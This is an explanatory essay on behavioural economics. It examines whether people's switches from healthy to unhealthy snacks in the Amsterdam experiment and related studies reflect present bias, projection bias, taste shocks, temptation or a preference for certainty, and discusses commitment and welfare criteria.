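Here V is the present value of a reward R that is D days away, and k measures impatience. A reward loses half its value after 1/k days, which is its half-life. For chocolate bars, the median half-life fell from 35 days when people had eaten to 3 days when they were hungry. It also fell from 90 days to 40 for money and from 40 to 12 for song downloads, though neither would have relieved their hunger right away.

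Impatience of this kind could look like an empathy gap. In Read and van Leeuwen's numerical example, the healthy snack yields 25 at first and 200 later, and the unhealthy one yields 100 each time. Suppose a person chooses a week before getting the snack, and the later effects come a week after it. With a half-life of 35 days, the healthy snack is worth 164 and the unhealthy one 155. If hunger shortens the half-life to 3 days, the values are 43 and 48, so the person orders the unhealthy snack. The person predicts their future appetite correctly, but hunger makes them give less weight to the later health effects. With the half-lives for money, the healthy snack stays ahead whether or not the person is hungry. So this explanation of the Amsterdam results works only if hungry people discount their future health about as steeply as they discount chocolate.

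### Choosing for a later appetite

de-Magistris and Gracia (2016), in *Assessing Projection Bias in Consumers’ Food Preferences*, ran an auction in Spain that helps to separate the two explanations. They recruited 98 shoppers, excluded nine who weren't hungry at the start, and asked the rest to bid for four sheep's milk cheeses. The researchers would deliver the cheese the next day, either before lunch (when people expected to be hungry) or after it. Everyone bid three times while hungry, ate until they were full, and then bid three more times. The average bids per 100 grams were:

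| | Delivery before lunch | Delivery after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding while hungry | €1.29 | €1.15 |
| Bidding after eating | €1.22 | €1.00 |

People bid about 11 cents more on average when they were hungry, although their hunger would not last until the cheese arrived. If hunger had only made them impatient, they should have bid less for food they couldn't have until the next day. The higher bids therefore fit an empathy gap better than impatience.

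de-Magistris and Gracia also count the higher bids for delivery before lunch as evidence of projection bias, but those bids only show people allowing for their future hunger.

The same rough calculation used for the Amsterdam results gives an α of about 0.38 here (11 cents of the 29-cent difference between the top left and bottom right of the table), almost the same as Amsterdam's 0.37. The match is partly luck, since the comparison gives 0.24 for delivery before lunch and 0.52 for delivery after lunch.

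The main weakness is that the hungry rounds always came first. Bids fell by about 7 cents between the first and second rounds, before anyone had eaten, probably because people were learning how the auction worked. The 11-cent average therefore overstates the effect of hunger. After the second round, bids barely changed until the meal, fell by about another 7 cents straight after it, and then stayed roughly level, which suggests that eating did reduce them. Some people should have started full to rule out other effects of the order or the break.

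According to de-Magistris and Gracia, an earlier study by Briz, Drichoutis and House (2015) also found projection bias in an auction for a ham and cheese sandwich. Like the Amsterdam experiment, it relied on the time of day to vary hunger.

The childbirth study that Loewenstein used to support the empathy gap may be weaker evidence than he thought. Read and colleagues say that, contrary to his account, almost all the women who changed their minds were first-time mothers, who might not have known how painful labour would be. Inexperience is a much less likely explanation for mistakes about hunger, which people feel every day.

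Of the two 1998 findings, the shift towards unhealthy food when people choose on the day has stronger later support. Experiments with real food found it again among German pupils and in two American cities, although it was smaller each time and did not appear in the healthiness of whole canteen meals. Far fewer direct tests support the effect of present hunger on choices for later, and the most informative of them did not vary the order in which people were hungry and full.

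## What a change of mind proves about preferences

People switched to unhealthy snacks even in HH and SS, where their hunger was the same both times, so Read and van Leeuwen attributed the switch to present bias rather than poor prediction. Keeping the time of day the same also helps control for other things people might misjudge, such as how tired they will be at half past four.

Other economists have read such results the same way. Sprenger (2015), in *Judging Experimental Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, complained that most experiments ask people about nearer and more distant rewards on only a single day. He argued that a proper test needs a revision design, and he counted any disagreement between the initial and revised choices as evidence of inconsistency. He named the Amsterdam experiment as one of the few to have run this test.

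### Switching without inconsistency

Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, objected that people can also change their minds because they have learned something. People don't know exactly what they will feel like eating in a week. Economists call unpredictable changes in what people want taste shocks, and even someone with consistent preferences will sometimes drop a plan because of them.

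Their example uses the Amsterdam figures. When the snack arrives, there is an 80% chance that the unhealthy one is better by 1 unit of utility, and a 20% chance that the person feels gorged and craves something healthy, which makes the unhealthy one worse by 5. Someone who doesn't yet know which will happen expects the unhealthy snack to be worse by 0.2 on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2), so they order the healthy one.

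Suppose 38% of people are in that position and the other 62% already know how they will feel. All of the 38% order the healthy snack, and so do the one in five of the others who know they will feel gorged, for a total of 50%. On the day, everybody knows how they feel, and only the 20% who feel gorged take the healthy snack.

Nobody in the example is inconsistent, yet about 30% of people switch from the healthy snack to the unhealthy one. (Strack and Taubinsky put this at 38%, but a fifth of the people who were unsure turn out to feel gorged and keep the healthy snack.) Nobody switches the other way, because everyone who ordered the unhealthy snack already knew they would want it. In Amsterdam, 35% of participants switched from healthy to unhealthy and 2.5% switched the other way, so the invented numbers are fairly close.

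Strack and Taubinsky then proved that a revision design with two options can rule out consistent preferences only if the later ranking always reverses the earlier one. If even a few of the people who planned on fruit still want it on the day, some set of consistent preferences will fit the data.

The reason is that a choice reveals which snack a person prefers but not by how much. Let p be the probability that someone who planned on fruit prefers the unhealthy snack on the day, and a the average advantage of the unhealthy snack when that happens. Let b be the average advantage of fruit the rest of the time. Planning on fruit makes sense if

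$$(1-p)\,b \ge p\,a, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{b}{a} \ge \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A large enough b will satisfy this unless p equals 1. Strack and Taubinsky know of no revision experiment with results that extreme.

The same problem affects estimates of β. In another of their examples, people plan to split some work equally between two dates, but on the first date they do an average of 45% of it. The same data can imply a β of 0.15 (extreme present bias) or 8.17 (an extreme preference for the future), depending on what people learned in between and how quickly the work becomes tiring. In the journal version, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) conclude that revision designs "require stronger identification assumptions than perhaps previously appreciated".

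### How much better the fruit would have to be

The formula doesn't rule out consistency in Amsterdam, but it does set a condition for it. Of the 99 people who planned on fruit, 70 switched and 29 did not. If they were consistent and all alike, and their surprises were independent, the average advantage of fruit for those who kept it must have been at least 70/29, or 2.4, times the average advantage of the unhealthy snack for those who switched. The minimum ratio is 9/2, or 4.5, in HH, where nine switched and two did not, but only 1.6 in SS.

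Sampling error is large, especially in HH. By a rough calculation, the 95% range is about 1.5 to 4 for the whole sample. For the 11 people in HH, it is about 1 to more than 40, so the 4.5 is weak evidence.

A ratio of 2.4 is not absurd, because fruit wouldn't need a huge advantage on the other days if most people only slightly preferred the Mars bar. But the participants had presumably eaten plenty of apples and chocolate bars before, so it is hard to see what so many of them could have learned about either in a week. Feeling too full could explain a craving for fruit after a big lunch, but it is a poor explanation for the choices of people who were hungry late in the afternoon.

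The consistent account also depends on the rare, strong feelings favouring fruit. If people occasionally had an overwhelming craving for chocolate and otherwise slightly preferred an apple, they would order the chocolate as insurance and usually switch to the apple. This pattern of cravings seems at least as realistic, but only five people switched in that direction. The direction of the switches is therefore compatible with consistent preferences but is better evidence for present bias, which predicts it.

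The 99 people probably differed, which could make the requirement harder to meet. Suppose 20 of the 29 who kept their fruit would have wanted it whatever happened. They had no uncertainty to resolve, so the other nine would have to balance the 70 who switched, and the ratio would rise to 70/9, or about 7.8. Nobody knows how many people were certain to want fruit, because each participant chose only once in advance and once on the day.

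Strack and Taubinsky have some evidence that people's feelings vary a lot. In the Chicago and Los Angeles grocery study, customers' tendency to switch towards unhealthy food on one occasion correlated at only 0.2 to 0.33 with their tendency on another. If each occasion reflects a stable trait plus unrelated noise, the trait's share of the variation equals the correlation, or 20% to 33%. Strack and Taubinsky put the share at 4% to 11% because they square the correlation, but the square measures how well one occasion predicts the other. Most of the variation still comes from something else, although that could include temptation that is stronger on some days than others.

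Strack and Taubinsky think it is unlikely to be a coincidence that people in most such experiments switch towards whatever is more immediately gratifying, and they recommend updating cautiously on that pattern. Their advice seems right for the Amsterdam experiment. Taste shocks alone are an unconvincing explanation for the switches, but they make it impossible to tell how much of the 32-point shift is due to present bias.

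### Temptation and consistent preferences

Even if taste shocks played no part, the people who switched may still have had consistent preferences. In 2001 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published a model in which people care about the options available to them as well as the one they choose. Turning down a tempting option leaves them worse off than if it hadn't been available.

Suppose an apple is worth 10 to someone and a Mars bar 6, but resisting a Mars bar within reach costs 5.

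| Available on the day | Value of taking the apple | Value of taking the Mars bar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple only | 10 | – | Apple, worth 10 |
| Mars bar only | – | 6 | Mars bar, worth 6 |
| Both | 10 − 5 = 5 | 6 | Mars bar, worth 6 |

When choosing in advance, the person believes the choice is final and expects only the snack they name. They name the apple, which is worth 10. A week later the researcher unexpectedly holds out all the snacks, and the person takes the Mars bar. If asked in advance what they would want with both snacks in front of them, they would have said the Mars bar. Their preferences for each situation never changed, but they ended up in a situation they had not planned for.

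On this basis, Ericson and Laibson distinguish inconsistent choices from inconsistent preferences. They call preferences consistent if what a person wants in advance for a later date, in given circumstances, is what they want in those circumstances when the date comes. The circumstances include the person's bodily state and the options on offer. By this definition, someone with present bias has inconsistent preferences, because in advance they would want to take the apple even with the Mars bar on offer.

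Ericson and Laibson argue that binding choices alone can't reveal whether preferences are consistent in this sense. Researchers would have to ask people what they would like to choose in each situation and make clear that the answer isn't binding. Read and van Leeuwen asked only which snack people wanted. Their results therefore fit both temptation and present bias, and people may well be subject to both.

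### Certainty as well as immediacy

A snack offered now is certain as well as immediate, whereas one promised for next week might never arrive, and any health benefit is less certain still. Psychologists have long known that people give extra weight to certain outcomes, so some of what looks like present bias could be a preference for certainty.

*Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) describes an earlier study by Keren and Roelofsma that suggests the same, though the money was imaginary. Offered $50 now or $55 in four weeks, 82% of people chose the $50, but only 37% did so when both payments were delayed by another 26 weeks. When each payment had only a 50% chance of arriving, the figures were 39% and 33%. Adding risk removed most of the special appeal of getting the money now.

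Reddinger tested the idea with real work. Online workers divided 360 tasks, each of which involved counting the zeros in a string of digits, between two consecutive Wednesdays. They chose on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday, just before the work started. In the baseline group, each of ten choices had a 10% chance of being the one that counted. In another group, some workers learned before choosing on the first Wednesday that this choice would definitely count.

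Among the 180 workers who finished, Reddinger estimated β at 0.895 in the baseline group and 0.281 when the choice was certain to count. Taste shocks don't easily explain the difference, because both groups had the same two days to find out how busy Wednesday would be. The size of the effect is much less secure, because the standard error on the 0.281 estimate is 0.19, and in a 2024 version of the paper Reddinger had estimated 1.009 and 0.581 from the same experiment using a different statistical method. Certainty lowered β in both versions, but the baseline group showed present bias only in the later one.

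In Amsterdam, each person's choice on the day was certain to count. This could help explain why the shift there was larger than in the Bavarian canteen, where an order might have only a one in four chance of being served. It doesn't explain why the German pupils and the American grocery customers shifted so little, since their later choices were certain to count too. Reddinger's experiment also involved putting off a chore, and nobody knows whether certainty has the same effect on a choice between an apple and a Mars bar.

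### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ in whether people should want commitment.

| Explanation | Why people switch | Are preferences consistent? | Do people want commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste shocks | They find out what they feel like eating | Yes | No, they want to stay flexible |
| Present bias | They give extra weight to the present | No | Yes, if they foresee that they will switch |
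| Temptation | Resisting is costly when the snack is there | Yes | Yes, even if they would resist |
| Preference for certainty | They give extra weight to a sure thing | No | No, according to Ericson and Laibson |

The temptation example shows why some people might want a commitment that doesn't change what they eat. If resisting the Mars bar reduced the person's utility by 3 instead of 5, they would take the apple and end up with 7. They would still prefer the researcher to bring only the apple, which would give them 10. Someone who had present bias but lost no utility by resisting temptation would gain nothing from such a commitment.

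This could explain why, in the grocery study, the customers who had stuck to their first order were the most willing to commit. But the model implies that people who give in should also want commitment if they foresee the temptation. In the original example, removing the Mars bar raises the person's utility from 6 to 10. Temptation alone therefore doesn't explain why the customers who had changed their orders were less interested in committing.

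In a 2021 revision of their paper, Strack and Taubinsky say that accepting a commitment does refute consistency, though it can't show how inconsistent someone is. In their next revision, they caution that some people accept by mistake, while others with real self-control problems refuse because they value flexibility. Sprenger reports that in one experiment on work, measured inconsistency explained only about 5% of the variation in demand for commitment. In *Choice reversal without temptation* (2015), Casari and Dragone found that many people changed their choices and also wanted flexibility, which fits taste shocks better than a struggle for self-control.

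Some people do pay to restrict themselves. Ericson and Laibson describe an experiment by Schilbach with rickshaw drivers in India, many of whom drank heavily. About a third gave up roughly 10% of their daily income for a week by choosing payments that required them to be sober over payments that didn't. But people usually accept commitment only when it is free.

Strack and Taubinsky propose a different test, which measures how strongly people prefer each option. Researchers would ask people, both in advance and on the day, how much money they would give up to get their preferred snack. People would pay much later, so the value of the money should not depend on how hungry they are when asked. If preferences are consistent, the amount someone says in advance that they would pay for fruit should equal the average amount they would pay on the day.

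Suppose a person would pay $1 in advance to have fruit instead of the unhealthy snack. On the day, there is a 0.8 chance that they would pay $1 to have the unhealthy snack instead of fruit, and a 0.2 chance that they would pay $5 to have fruit instead of the unhealthy snack. The average value of having fruit is 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20, which is less than the $1 they would pay in advance. Taste shocks can't account for the difference, because a consistent person would have allowed for them in advance.

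In Amsterdam, prices like these would have shown whether the people who kept their fruit valued it 2.4 times as much as the others valued switching. They would not have separated present bias from temptation or from a mistaken forecast, since each can lower the average price of fruit on the day. Separating them would also require an offer of commitment or the kind of non-binding question that Ericson and Laibson suggest. Augenblick and Rabin have used pricing for unpleasant work. According to Ericson and Laibson, Augenblick and Rabin estimated β at about 0.8, and the workers expected almost no present bias in themselves.

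### Which choice should count

Someone who plans to eat an apple but then takes a Mars bar has made two choices, and economists disagree about which one shows what is good for that person. Ericson and Laibson avoid the term "present bias" for this general pattern because "bias implies a prejudgment that the behavior is a mistake".

If taste shocks caused the switch, the later choice is the better guide to the person's preferences, since they knew more when they made it. Holding them to the apple would leave them worse off. The later choice is also the better guide if they had misjudged their future appetite.

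The answer is less simple under the temptation model. In the example with a resistance cost of 5, the person is better off if nobody offers a Mars bar (10 instead of 6). But if the Mars bar is in front of them, making them take the apple leaves them worse off than letting them have the Mars bar (5 instead of 6). An employer who accepted this model would remove the chocolate from the tray and wouldn't criticize anyone for choosing it.

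The usual approach to present bias is to judge welfare with β set to 1, which favours the advance choice. The immediate pleasure of the unhealthy snack still counts in full, but so do the later effects of both snacks. Supporters argue that the preference for the healthy snack is persistent, because the person holds it on every day except the day they eat. Critics can reply that a preference isn't a mistake just because it is brief, and that the person choosing on the day is still the same person.

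Another approach is to treat the person at each date as a separate individual, and to count a change as an improvement only if it makes at least one of them better off and none worse off. This can't settle the snack choice, because the person planning prefers the apple and the person eating prefers the Mars bar.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel argue that economists should never overrule a choice, and accept that this will sometimes leave two options unranked. Beshears and colleagues reply that people can choose against their interests, so researchers should look for other evidence of those interests. By Bernheim and Rangel's standard, the Amsterdam choices give a clear ranking of healthy and unhealthy snacks for the 125 people who chose the same kind both times, but no ranking for the 75 who switched.
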